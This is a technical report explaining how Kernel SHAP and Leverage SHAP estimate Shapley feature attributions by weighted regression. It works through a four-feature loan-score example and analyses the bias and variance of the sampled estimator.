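# Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP: estimating Shapley feature attributions by regression, and the trade between bias and variance

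## Shapley values as feature attributions, and how an estimate of them can go wrong

Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP are algorithms for estimating Shapley values, which divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its input features. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to models by treating the features as players and the prediction as their earnings. The number of evaluations needed for an exact calculation doubles with every added feature, so for most models people estimate the values from a sample. The algorithms differ in how much their estimates vary from one run to the next and in whether those estimates are right on average.

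Feature attribution means giving each input a number for its part in one prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the attributions express how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. Attributions are easy to compute for a linear model. Each one is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and some reference value. Most models in use today are not linear, so the effect of a high income may depend on the applicant's debts, and then no single coefficient describes it.

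### The value function

Measuring what a feature contributes requires comparing predictions with and without it, but most models accept only complete inputs. The usual solution is to give the missing features replacement values. For a coalition S, which is any subset of the n features, the value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep the applicant's real values and the others take replacement values.

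The simplest replacement is a fixed baseline, a single reference input. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, represent this with a vector z of zeros and ones, where a 1 selects the applicant's value for a feature and a 0 selects the baseline's. With three features and z = (1,0,1), the model receives the applicant's first and third values and the baseline's second.

The choice of baseline can change attributions a great deal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares two linear models that make identical predictions from height, weight and gender, and explains both against a baseline of all zeros. One model codes male as 0 and the other as 1. For the same man, gender receives an attribution of 0 in the first model and −10 in the second, because the baseline's zero means "male" in the first and "female" in the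 second.

A common alternative is to average over background data. For each coalition S, one fills in the absent features from each of many dataset rows, runs the model on each completed input, and takes the mean output as v(S). The resulting Shapley values equal the average of the fixed-baseline Shapley values over the same rows. Averaging reduces the dependence on any single reference input, but with 100 background rows, each evaluation of v takes 100 runs of the model.

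A conditional version draws the replacement values only from cases that agree with the applicant on the features present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defined its attributions this way and then assumed independent features to make them computable. Under that assumption, the conditional version reduces to the plain average. Without it, the conditional version can credit features the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not have body mass index among its inputs, but body mass index still received high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

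Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that the value function v is the most important choice in feature attribution, since no rule for dividing credit can repair a badly chosen v. That seems right, so even an accurate estimate of the Shapley values is misleading if v is. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, the paper behind Leverage SHAP, take v as given and study only how to estimate its Shapley values efficiently.

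### The formula and its four axioms

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value φᵢ is a weighted average of these changes over all coalitions S that do not contain i:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, s)

Here s is the size of S, and C(n−1, s) is the number of coalitions of that size without feature i. The formula averages the marginal contributions within each size from 0 to n−1, then averages the n results with equal weight. Equivalently, one can add the features one at a time in every possible order and average the change from adding feature i.

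The case for this weighting rests on Shapley's theorem, restated in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), that no other rule satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to v(all features) − v(no features). Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither. The dummy (or null-player) axiom requires an attribution of zero for a feature that changes the value of no coalition it joins. Additivity requires that, when one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

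All four axioms apply to v, and only indirectly to the model. In the body mass index case, a feature the model doesn't use can therefore get a nonzero attribution without violating the dummy axiom, because the conditional v still depends on that feature.

### A loan score with four features

A small invented game makes all this concrete. A loan score depends on four features, and its value function is

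v(S) = 50 + 6x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₂x₃x₄

where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is in S and 0 otherwise. The sixteen coalitions have these values:

| Size | Coalitions and their values |
|---|---|
| 0 | { }: 50 |
| 1 | {1}: 56, {2}: 53, {3}: 50, {4}: 50 |
| 2 | {1,2}: 63, {1,3}: 56, {1,4}: 56, {2,3}: 53, {2,4}: 53, {3,4}: 50 |
| 3 | {1,2,3}: 63, {1,2,4}: 63, {1,3,4}: 56, {2,3,4}: 59 |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4}: 69 |

The applicant scores 69 and the baseline scores 50, which leaves 19 points to divide among the features. Features 1 and 2 each add points on their own, and having both adds another 4. Features 3 and 4 add points only when both are present along with feature 2.

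Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved a shortcut for such cases: the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members. The axioms explain why. Treat the term 6x₂x₃x₄ as a game of its own. Feature 1 is a dummy in it and gets nothing, the other three are interchangeable and so get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts sum to 6, so each gets 2. In the same way 4x₁x₂ gives 2 points each to features 1 and 2. Additivity then permits adding everything up:

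- Feature 1: 6 + 2 = 8
- Feature 2: 3 + 2 + 2 = 7
- Feature 3: 2
- Feature 4: 2

The total is 19, as it should be. The formula gives the same answer but takes more steps. Feature 3 changes the score only when it joins {2,4} or {1,2,4}, by 6 points each time. Its average marginal contribution is therefore 0 at coalition size 0, 0 at size 1, 2 at size 2 (where it changes the score for one coalition in three) and 6 at size 3. The mean of these four averages is 2.

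The shortcut works here because the formula shows the interactions explicitly. Nobody has such a formula for a neural network, and recovering all the interaction terms requires evaluating all 2^n coalitions. Four features need 16 evaluations and twenty need about a million. Thirty need about a billion, which takes twelve days at a thousand evaluations per second, for one prediction. No efficient algorithm is likely to work for every v, because exact calculation is NP-hard in general (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*). Chen and colleagues do describe fast exact methods for linear models and decision trees, whose structure makes the calculation easier.

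### Bias, variance and total error

In all other cases, one needs an estimator, a procedure that approximates the Shapley values from a limited number m of evaluations of v. The estimators in this report choose their coalitions at random, so two runs on the same prediction generally give different answers. An estimator can be wrong because of bias or variance. Its bias is the difference between its average result over many runs and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between a single result and that average.

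The mean squared error, the average squared distance between a result and the truth, combines the two:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

We can see this by writing the error of one run as the estimate minus the estimator's average, plus that average minus the truth. The first difference averages to zero over repeated runs, so the cross term vanishes when we average the squared error, leaving only the two squared terms. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) applies this decomposition to all features at once by summing their squared errors.

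An unbiased estimator can therefore be worse than a biased one. Suppose the true value for feature 1 is 8, and consider two invented estimators. Estimator A returns 4 or 12 with equal probability. It is right on average, but every result is off by 4, so its variance and mean squared error are both 16. Estimator B returns 7.5 or 9.5 with equal probability. Its average is 8.5, so it has a bias of 0.5, a variance of 1 and a mean squared error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. B is the better choice for someone who can run an estimator only once.

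Averaging K independent estimates divides the variance by K, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but it leaves the bias unchanged, because the bias is the same in every run. After 100 runs, A's error has fallen to 16/100 = 0.16. B's is 1/100 + 0.25 = 0.26, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.25. The two errors are equal at K = 60. A small bias therefore matters more to an analyst who combines estimates from very many runs than to one who explains a single loan decision.

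The bias in this example stays fixed because each run stays the same size. If a single run is made larger instead, the relevant property is consistency. Covert and Lee call an estimator consistent if it converges to the true Shapley values as the number of samples grows. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use the word for an estimator that returns the true values when run on all the coalitions. Under either definition, a consistent estimator may be biased at every smaller sample size. Averaging 60 runs of such an estimator with 100 evaluations each keeps the bias of a 100-evaluation run, so it is not equivalent to one run with 6,000 evaluations, even though the total number of evaluations is the same.

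### Direct Monte Carlo sampling

The older way to estimate Shapley values is to sample marginal contributions and average them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Mann and Shapley used Monte Carlo methods on electoral-college voting games in 1960. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009) developed a general sampling method for cooperative games, and a year later Štrumbelj and Kononenko used sampling to explain individual predictions.

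We can estimate φ₃ in the loan game by sampling. For each draw, we pick a size from 0 to 3 with equal chances, pick a random coalition of that size from the features other than 3, and record how much v changes when feature 3 is added. The estimate is the average of these differences. Each difference is 6 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2, which equals φ₃, and the estimator is unbiased. A single draw has variance 8 and the average of K draws has variance 8/K, so reducing the typical error to half a point takes 32 draws, or 64 evaluations of v.

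That is far more draws than needed for a game with only 16 coalitions. But the 8/K does not involve 2^n, so a similar number of draws could be enough for a feature in a much larger model if its marginal contributions varied about as much. Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws, however, and every feature needs its own draws because each pair of evaluations, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S), is used only in the estimate for feature i. At 32 draws per feature, a model with 79 features would need 5,056 evaluations.

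A partial remedy is to add the features one at a time in a random order, evaluating the model at each step. In the order 2, 4, 1, 3, the loan score goes from 50 to 53, 53, 63 and 69, so the marginal contributions of those features are 3, 0, 10 and 6. Five evaluations give one draw for each of the four features, whereas separate pairs would take eight. With many features the saving approaches one half. The four contributions also sum to 19 in every order, so the final estimates always satisfy the efficiency axiom. But each intermediate evaluation is used only for the feature just added and the next one.

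Separate sampling does have the advantage of allowing more draws for the features that need them. In the loan game, a single draw has a variance of 16 for feature 2 but only 4 for feature 1, so giving both features the same number of draws is wasteful. Chen and colleagues tested several estimators on tree-based models for three datasets. A version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features, but with 280 features, two methods that sampled each feature separately and adapted the number of draws converged faster, probably because many of the features hardly mattered. When they added 100 irrelevant features to the 10-feature dataset, the adaptive methods were affected least.

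When no such imbalance exists, it helps to use each evaluation in the estimate for every feature. Maximum sample reuse does this with Monte Carlo sampling, and Kernel SHAP does it by treating the Shapley values as the solution of a weighted regression.

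## Shapley values as the solution of a weighted regression

A linear function of coalitions gives each feature a fixed number of points, whatever other features are present. No linear function reproduces the loan score exactly, because features 1 and 2 add 6 and 3 points on their own but 13 together. Finding the linear function closest to v over all the coalitions is a regression problem. The solution depends on how much weight each coalition gets, and for one choice of weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

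### The theorem

Write a linear function as g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ, and consider only the functions that equal v on the empty coalition and on the full one. Exactly one of them minimises the weighted squared error

Σ w(s) [v(z) − g(z)]², with w(s) = 1/(C(n,s) s (n−s)),

where the sum runs over all the other coalitions. Its coefficients β₁, …, βₙ are the Shapley values of v. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give the theorem in essentially this form. It assumes nothing about v, which can come from a neural network as well as from a formula.

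The weight w(s), called the Shapley kernel, depends only on the size of a coalition and is largest for very small and very large ones. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. In the loan game the weights are 1/12, 1/24 and 1/12 for sizes 1, 2 and 3.

Papers scale the kernel differently. Lundberg and Lee multiply w(s) by n − 1. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026), which extends the regression to interaction terms, uses 1/C(n−2, s−1), equal to n(n−1) times w(s). For the loan game, this gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1. All these versions have the same solution, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change where the minimum occurs.

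The formula for w(s) divides by s(n−s), which is zero for the empty and the full coalition. Their weight is therefore infinite, and any error on them would make the total error infinite, so the theorem admits only functions that match v on these two coalitions. On the empty coalition g(z) is β₀, so β₀ must equal v(no features). On the full coalition g(z) is β₀ plus all the other coefficients, so those coefficients must sum to v(all features) − v(no features), which is the efficiency constraint. In the loan game β₀ is 50 and the other four coefficients must sum to 19. Lundberg and Lee point out that a program can use these two equations to eliminate two unknowns, so it never has to handle an infinite weight.

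### Where the result comes from

The theorem comes from game theory, where Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published it in 1988. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) reports that the four solved the constrained problem for all positive weights that depend only on coalition size, with the Shapley value as one special case.

Dragan, in *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, credits Keane with solving a version of the underlying problem in 1968. Keane minimised the squared deviations of the errors v(z) − g(z) from their average, instead of the squared errors. If the weights depend only on size, both methods give the same solution, because every function that satisfies the two constraints has the same average error.

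Lundberg and Lee derived the kernel by starting from LIME, an existing explanation method. LIME ran a model on altered copies of an input and fitted a linear function to the outputs, with weights that its designers had chosen by rule of thumb. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would produce Shapley values instead. They reasoned that some weighting ought to work, because a Shapley value is built from averages and an average is the least-squares estimate of a set of numbers. For a decision tree with ten features, LIME's usual weights reversed the direction of some estimated effects. In a footnote to their 2017 paper, they say they discovered the parallel result from econometrics while preparing the manuscript.

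### Removing the constraint

The usual formulas for least squares let the unknowns take any values, but here they must sum to a fixed total, Δ = v(all features) − v(no features). Musco and Witter remove this constraint by starting from an equal split. Any coefficients that sum to Δ can be written as Δ/n for each feature plus adjustments that sum to zero. In the loan game, the equal split is 4.75 points each, and adding the adjustments 3.25, 2.25, −2.75 and −2.75 gives the Shapley values 8, 7, 2 and 2.

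We can use a matrix to make the adjustments sum to zero. Let P = I − 11′/n, where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of n ones and the prime means transpose. Multiplying a vector by P subtracts the vector's average from each of its entries, so the entries of Px sum to zero for every x. We can therefore search over all x and use Px as the adjustments.

The problem is now to minimise ‖Ax − b‖² with no constraint. Each coalition other than the empty and full ones supplies one row of A and one entry of b:

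- Row of A: √w(s) (z − (s/n)1)′
- Entry of b: √w(s) (v(z) − v(no features) − sΔ/n)

Squaring the errors turns the square roots into the weights w(s). Apart from the factor √w(s), a coalition's entry in b is the number of points it earns beyond an equal share for its size. The coalition {1,2} earns 13 points and its equal share is 9.5, so its entry without the factor is 3.5. Its row, also without the factor, is (½, ½, −½, −½).

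Musco and Witter write A as ZP, where the rows of Z are √w(s) z′. Adding the same number to every entry of x leaves Ax unchanged, so many vectors reach the minimum. They take the shortest such vector, whose entries sum to zero, and add Δ/n to each entry to get the coefficients. Covert and Lee keep the constraint and use a Lagrange multiplier, which gives the same solution.

### The proof

Solving a least-squares problem normally means inverting A′A, an n × n matrix that records how much the columns of A overlap. For this regression the matrix is very simple:

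A′A = P/n

Musco and Witter prove it by adding up weights. The entry of Z′Z for two different features i and j is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both. By symmetry, this is the same number c for every pair. The diagonal entry for feature i is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i, which exceeds c by the weight of those that contain i but not j.

There are C(n−2, s−1) such coalitions of size s, and multiplying by w(s) gives 1/(n(n−1)) at every size. Summing over the n − 1 sizes gives an excess of 1/n, so Z′Z = I/n + c11′. Multiplying Z′Z by P on the left and right gives P/n. The second term disappears because subtracting the average from a column of ones leaves zeros. In the loan game, the diagonal entries of Z′Z are 11/24 and the others are 5/24, a difference of 1/4.

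*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) has a shorter derivation, which also explains the factor s(n−s) in the kernel. If we pick a random coalition of size s, the covariance matrix of the entries of z is P multiplied by s(n−s)/(n(n−1)), which is largest at the middle sizes. The kernel gives all coalitions of size s a combined weight of 1/(s(n−s)). This cancels the factor s(n−s), so each size contributes P/(n(n−1)) to A′A, and the n − 1 sizes add up to P/n.

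With A′A this simple, the shortest minimiser is x = nA′b. Written out for feature i, it is a sum over coalitions of w(s)(nzᵢ − s) times the target v(z) − v(no features) − sΔ/n. The last part of the target drops out. It is the same for all coalitions of one size, and over those coalitions the factors nzᵢ − s sum to zero. Adding back the equal split gives a closed form:

φᵢ = Δ/n + Σ w(s)(nzᵢ − s)(v(z) − v(no features))

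This is the Shapley value, because each coalition's value has the same multiplier as in the original formula. If a coalition contains i, then zᵢ = 1 and its value is multiplied by w(s)(n−s) = 1/(n C(n−1, s−1)). If it does not, then zᵢ = 0 and its value is multiplied by −w(s)s = −1/(n C(n−1, s)). The signs match because the original formula adds v(S ∪ {i}) and subtracts v(S). The term Δ/n supplies the original formula's two remaining terms, v(all features)/n and −v(no features)/n. Subtracting v(no features) inside the sum has no effect, again because the factors cancel within each size.

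In the bachelor's thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, Van Batenburg (2025) judges Lundberg and Lee's own proof incomplete and gives a full one by a different method. The new proof uses the constraint to write the last coefficient as Δ minus the sum of the others, then solves for the other n − 1. The matrix to invert is then proportional to I plus a matrix of ones, which also has a simple inverse. But this method treats the last feature differently from the rest, so the proof needs separate cases depending on which features a coalition contains. The projection avoids these cases because it treats all features alike.

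### The loan game, coalition by coalition

For feature 1, the factor nzᵢ − s is 4 − s when the coalition contains the feature and −s when it does not. The table multiplies each coalition's points above 50 by this factor and adds up the results for each coalition size.

| Size | Weight | Coalitions with feature 1 | Coalitions without it | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 3 × 6 = 18 | −1 × 3 = −3 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
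| 2 | 1/24 | 2 × 25 = 50 | −2 × 6 = −12 | 38/24 ≈ 1.583 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1 × 32 = 32 | −3 × 9 = −27 | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 |

The weighted totals sum to 3.25, and adding the equal split of 4.75 gives 8, the Shapley value of feature 1. For feature 3, the weighted totals are −0.75, −1.083 and −0.917. They sum to −2.75, and adding 4.75 gives a Shapley value of 2.

The closed form uses every evaluation for every feature. For example, the value of {1,2}, 13 points, is multiplied by 2/24 for features 1 and 2 and by −2/24 for features 3 and 4.

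The residual of a coalition z is the difference between the game and the best linear function, v(z) − v(no features) − z′φ. This is the coalition's value relative to v(no features), minus the sum of its members' Shapley values.

| Coalition | Weight | Points above 50 | Sum of Shapley values | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/12 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| {2} | 1/12 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| {3} | 1/12 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
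| {4} | 1/12 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| {1,2} | 1/24 | 13 | 15 | −2 |
| {1,3} | 1/24 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| {1,4} | 1/24 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| {2,3} | 1/24 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| {2,4} | 1/24 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| {3,4} | 1/24 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| {1,2,3} | 1/12 | 13 | 17 | −4 |
| {1,2,4} | 1/12 | 13 | 17 | −4 |
| {1,3,4} | 1/12 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| {2,3,4} | 1/12 | 9 | 11 | −2 |

All fourteen residuals are negative because each interaction in this game adds value only when all its members are present, while the linear function adds a share of that value for each member present. The linear function gives the coalition {2,3} a value of 9, which includes 4 from shares of the three-way interaction and 2 from a share of the interaction between features 1 and 2. Neither interaction has all its members in {2,3}, so the residual is −6. In an ordinary regression with a free intercept, the residuals would average zero, but here the two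 constraints fix the intercept and the total.

The weighted squared error of this fit is 13.5. Because A′A = P/n, any other coefficients β that satisfy the constraint have an error of 13.5 + ‖β − φ‖²/n. The minimum is therefore unique, and moving a given distance from it raises the error by the same amount in every direction the constraint allows. The squared distance from the equal split to the Shapley values is 30.75, so the equal split has an error of 13.5 + 7.69 = 21.19.

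### What the kernel contributes

Other weights give other attributions. Faigle and Grabisch report that a regression with equal weights and no constraints produces the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size. In the loan game, this regression with a free intercept gives coefficients of 8, 6.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which sum to 17.5 instead of the 19 points to be divided.

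If the constraints are restored but the weights stay equal, the coefficients add up to the correct total but are still divided incorrectly among the features. The regression spreads the missing 1.5 points evenly, so the coefficients become 8.375, 6.875, 1.875 and 1.875. The whole shortfall comes from the interaction of features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 1 has no part in that interaction but still receives 0.375 points for it, which violates the dummy axiom. The constraints guarantee efficiency for any weights, but satisfying the dummy axiom also requires the right weights.

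Faigle and Grabisch also prove that every attribution rule that is linear in v solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints. The regression is therefore a weak argument for preferring Shapley values to other rules. The case for Shapley values still rests on the axioms, and the regression is useful as a way to compute the values.

### Exact with all coalitions, approximate with fewer

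Fitting a linear function to all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values, even when the model is highly nonlinear. In the loan game, the four coefficients are exactly right, and the regression's error of 13.5 measures how far the score is from being linear. Musco and Witter's experiments include a model made of 100 decision trees with four input features. When their algorithm had enough evaluations to cover all 16 coalitions, the median squared error of its estimates, relative to the size of the true values, was about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is no more than rounding error.

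The full regression saves no evaluations, however. As Covert and Lee note, two evaluations are enough to satisfy the constraints, but an exact fit needs all the others as well. Running the regression on a sample of coalitions saves evaluations but introduces error.

The full regression gives the exact Shapley values even when its residuals are large, because the weighted residuals cancel. For each feature, w(s)(nzᵢ − s) times the residual sums to zero over all the coalitions. For feature 1 in the loan game, the three coalition sizes contribute 2/12, 12/24 and −8/12. In a sample, some of these terms are missing and the rest generally do not cancel, so the coefficients shift. If we fit the loan game to only its four single-feature coalitions, still requiring the coefficients to total 19, they are 8.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 2.5 instead of 8, 7, 2 and 2. If the score were linear, every residual would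 be zero and the same four coalitions would give the exact answer.

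## Kernel SHAP: regression on sampled coalitions, and where its bias comes from

Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a random sample of coalitions. The resulting error is mostly variance, with a small bias that arises because the regression divides one random quantity by another computed from the same draws.

### The algorithm

Lundberg and Lee proposed the method in 2017. In the form that Covert and Lee analyse, it has four steps:

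1. Evaluate v on the empty and the full coalition. This gives v(no features) and the total Δ to divide.
2. Draw m coalitions independently from the other 2^n − 2, each with probability proportional to its kernel weight w(s).
3. Evaluate v on every coalition drawn.
4. Find the coefficients that sum to Δ and minimise the sum of squared errors over the sample, counting every draw equally.

Step 2 does not require a list of all the coalitions. The coalitions of size s have a combined weight of 1/(s(n−s)), so a program can pick a size with probability proportional to that weight and then pick a random coalition of that size. In the loan game, sizes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

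Step 4 uses no weights because the kernel has already determined how often each coalition appears. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, mention that one could instead draw all coalitions with equal probability and weight their errors by the kernel. That seems wasteful when there are many features. With 20 features, coalitions of size 1 or 19 carry 30% of the kernel's weight, but equal probabilities produce one only about once in 26,000 draws. Drawing by the kernel produces them 30% of the time. Musco and Witter still call drawing by the kernel a heuristic, since the regression theorem does not require the sampling probabilities to match the weights.

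The draws are independent, so the same coalition can come up more than once. A repeated coalition counts each time in the regression, but v has to be evaluated on it only once, so m draws take at most m + 2 evaluations. Because of repeats, the estimate can still be wrong after 2^n draws, even though evaluating each coalition once would give the exact answer. The SHAP library's version largely avoids this problem.

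### The closed form

Covert and Lee solve step 4 with two averages over the sample:

Â = (1/m) Σ zz′ and b̂ = (1/m) Σ z (v(z) − v(no features))

These are not sample versions of the A and b in Musco and Witter's projected regression, because here the rows keep their zeros and ones. The entry of Â for features i and j is the share of sampled coalitions that contain both, and the diagonal entry for i is the share that contain i. Entry i of b̂ adds up the points earned by the sampled coalitions that contain i and divides by m. The estimate is

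φ̂ = Â⁻¹ [ b̂ − 1 (1′Â⁻¹b̂ − Δ) / (1′Â⁻¹1) ]

The product Â⁻¹b̂ is the least-squares solution without the efficiency constraint. The fraction measures how far those coefficients are from summing to Δ, and the formula uses it to adjust them so that they do.

If the sample consists of the loan game's four single-feature coalitions, Â is I/4 and the unconstrained coefficients are 6, 3, 0 and 0. Their sum is 10 points short of the required 19, so the formula adds 2.5 to each, which makes the estimate for feature 1 8.5. If the sample instead consists of the four three-feature coalitions, the estimates are 6, 9, 2 and 2. The true value for feature 1 is 8, so the first sample gives an estimate 0.5 too high and the second gives one 2 too low.

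The formula works only if Â is invertible, which requires at least n different coalitions. But the constrained problem can have a unique solution with n − 1, because the constraint supplies one more equation. Solving the problem is fast, and evaluating v usually takes most of the computing time.

### Lundberg and Lee's experiments

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and with Shapley sampling values, the older method that samples each feature's marginal contributions separately. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For each number of model evaluations, they ran every method 200 times and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates for a single feature.

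Kernel SHAP came closer to the true values with fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling did. LIME's results could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

Kernel SHAP in this comparison used a debiased lasso instead of plain least squares. A debiased lasso is a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero and then corrects for having shrunk the others. The "bias" in its name comes from the penalty on large coefficients, not from the sampling discussed below. Lundberg and Lee say the advantage was greatest when they added such a penalty, so the plots probably overstate what the four basic steps achieve, especially for the tree that ignores 97 of its features. The comparison also covers only two features from two trees, which is little evidence for a general claim about efficiency.

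Their other experiments tested how well Shapley values work as explanations. In one, 52 people divided a profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The profit depended only on the highest score, and the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. In this test and another with 30 people, the most common human answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the results from LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. Neither test measured how accurately Shapley values can be estimated from a sample of coalitions.

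### Why the estimate is biased

The 2017 paper does not prove that the regression theorem holds for a sample of coalitions. Merrick and Taly pointed this out in an appendix, where they said they knew of no proof that the sampled regression was an estimator of the Shapley values at all, "unbiased or otherwise". Their experiments showed no sign of bias, but the missing proof mattered because their confidence intervals assumed an unbiased estimator.

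Covert and Lee proved that φ̂ is consistent. As m grows, Â and b̂ converge to their averages over the whole kernel distribution, so φ̂ converges to the Shapley values. They could not determine whether φ̂ is unbiased for a fixed m. Both Â and b̂ are unbiased, but the estimate multiplies b̂ by the inverse of Â, and the average of a product or an inverse generally differs from the product or inverse of the averages.

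A regression with one unknown shows how sampling causes bias. Take the points (1,1) and (2,4) and fit a line through the origin. Least squares divides the sum of xy by the sum of x², so the slope for both points is (1 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 1.8. Now suppose we fit only one point, picked at random with equal chances. The slope is 1 if we draw (1,1) and 2 if we draw (2,4). The average is 1.5, so the bias is −0.3. The variance is 0.25 and the mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34.

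In this example Â is x², which is 1 or 4, and b̂ is xy, which is 1 or 8. Their averages are 2.5 and 4.5, exactly as in the full regression, and 4.5/2.5 is 1.8. The bias comes entirely from dividing before averaging, and it combines two effects:

- The average of 1/Â is 0.625, while 1 divided by the average of Â is only 0.4. If Â and b̂ came from separate draws, the mean slope would be 0.625 × 4.5 = 2.81, which is 1.01 too high.
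- Â and b̂ come from the same draw, so a large b̂ always meets a large Â. This lowers the mean slope by 1.31, to 1.5.

The two effects partly cancel here, and the sign of the bias depends on the data. If the second point were (2,1), the full fit would have a slope of 0.6 and the one-point fits would average 0.75, so the bias would be positive.

That version of the example comes from *Unbiased estimators for random design regression* by Dereziński, Warmuth and Hsu (2019), who report that least squares on independent draws is almost always biased. They also simulated a regression with five normally distributed inputs and a cubic response, and averaged the coefficients from many separate samples. As they averaged more samples, the error of the average stopped falling at a level set by the bias. That level was lower when each sample was larger.

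They also found a way to remove the bias by changing how points are drawn. In the full regression, the point at x = 2 counts four times as much as the point at x = 1, because the fit depends on x². If we draw it four times as often, the mean slope is (1/5) × 1 + (4/5) × 2 = 1.8, which matches the full regression. With d unknowns, we can remove the bias by adding d points to an independent sample, provided we draw those d points jointly by a rule that favours points in very different directions. The theorem covers any distribution of inputs with finite second moments, so it should also apply to Kernel SHAP, with n − 1 extra coalitions. Whether that is worth doing depends on how large the bias is.

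### Only interactions cause error

For a coalition z, let e be its residual from the exact fit and let u = z − (s/n)1 be its row with the average removed. Provided the sample determines the coefficients, the error of the estimate is

φ̂ − φ = M̂⁺ḡ, with M̂ = (1/m) Σ uu′ and ḡ = (1/m) Σ ue

The entries of every u sum to zero, and M̂⁺ is the inverse of M̂ on such vectors. The average of ḡ over repeated samples is zero because the weighted residuals cancel over all coalitions. If M̂ were the same in every sample, φ̂ would therefore be unbiased.

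If v is additive, meaning that it is a linear function of coalitions, every e is zero, so ḡ is zero and the estimate is exact. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, state that exactness requires the sampled rows to have full rank, n − 1. As an additive example, the loan score without its two interactions is 50 + 6x₁ + 3x₂. Three draws, {1}, {2} and {3}, are enough to give coefficients of 6, 3 and 0, and the constraint leaves 0 for feature 4. Any other full-rank sample gives the same answer.

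*Models as Approximations I* (2014) illustrates that a regression fit can depend on which x-values are sampled, even when the response has no noise. It fits lines to two random sets of x-values, and the lines differ only when the response is curved. Kernel SHAP's regression also has no noise, since evaluating a coalition twice gives the same value of v. Its error comes only from the choice of coalitions, and only when features interact.

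Adding a constant to v doesn't change the estimates from any sample, because the regression uses v only through the differences v(z) − v(no features) and Δ. These would all be the same if the loan score started at 1,050 instead of 50. If the sample has full rank, adding points for an individual feature changes that feature's estimate by exactly those points and leaves the errors unchanged. The errors for the loan score are therefore the same as those for its two interaction terms alone.

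### How quickly the bias shrinks

We can extend the two-point example to more draws by listing every possible sample:

| Draws | Bias | Standard deviation | Squared bias as a share of mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300 | 0.500 | 26% |
| 2 | −0.150 | 0.384 | 13% |
| 4 | −0.064 | 0.235 | 7% |
| 100 | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.4% |

From 4 draws to 100, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 7 and the bias by a factor of about 33. The error formula explains the difference. M̂ and ḡ are averages over m independent draws, so each typically differs from its long-run average by an amount proportional to 1/√m. The largest part of the error is M⁺ḡ, where M is the long-run average of M̂. This part has an average of zero and a standard deviation proportional to 1/√m. The next part, −M⁺(M̂ − M)M⁺ḡ, is proportional to 1/m because it multiplies two deviations of size 1/√m. Its average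 can be nonzero because both deviations come from the same draws.

The bias is therefore of order 1/m. Squared bias is of order 1/m² and variance of order 1/m, so doubling the sample halves the variance and divides the squared bias by four.

Averaging the 1/m part gives a usable approximation:

bias ≈ −(1/m) M⁺ E[h u e], with h = u′M⁺u

Here E means the average over the kernel distribution, and the leverage score h measures how strongly a coalition can pull the fit towards itself. When h is the same for every coalition, it factors out of the average and leaves E[ue], which is zero. This happens in games with two or three features, where symmetry cancels the bias completely.

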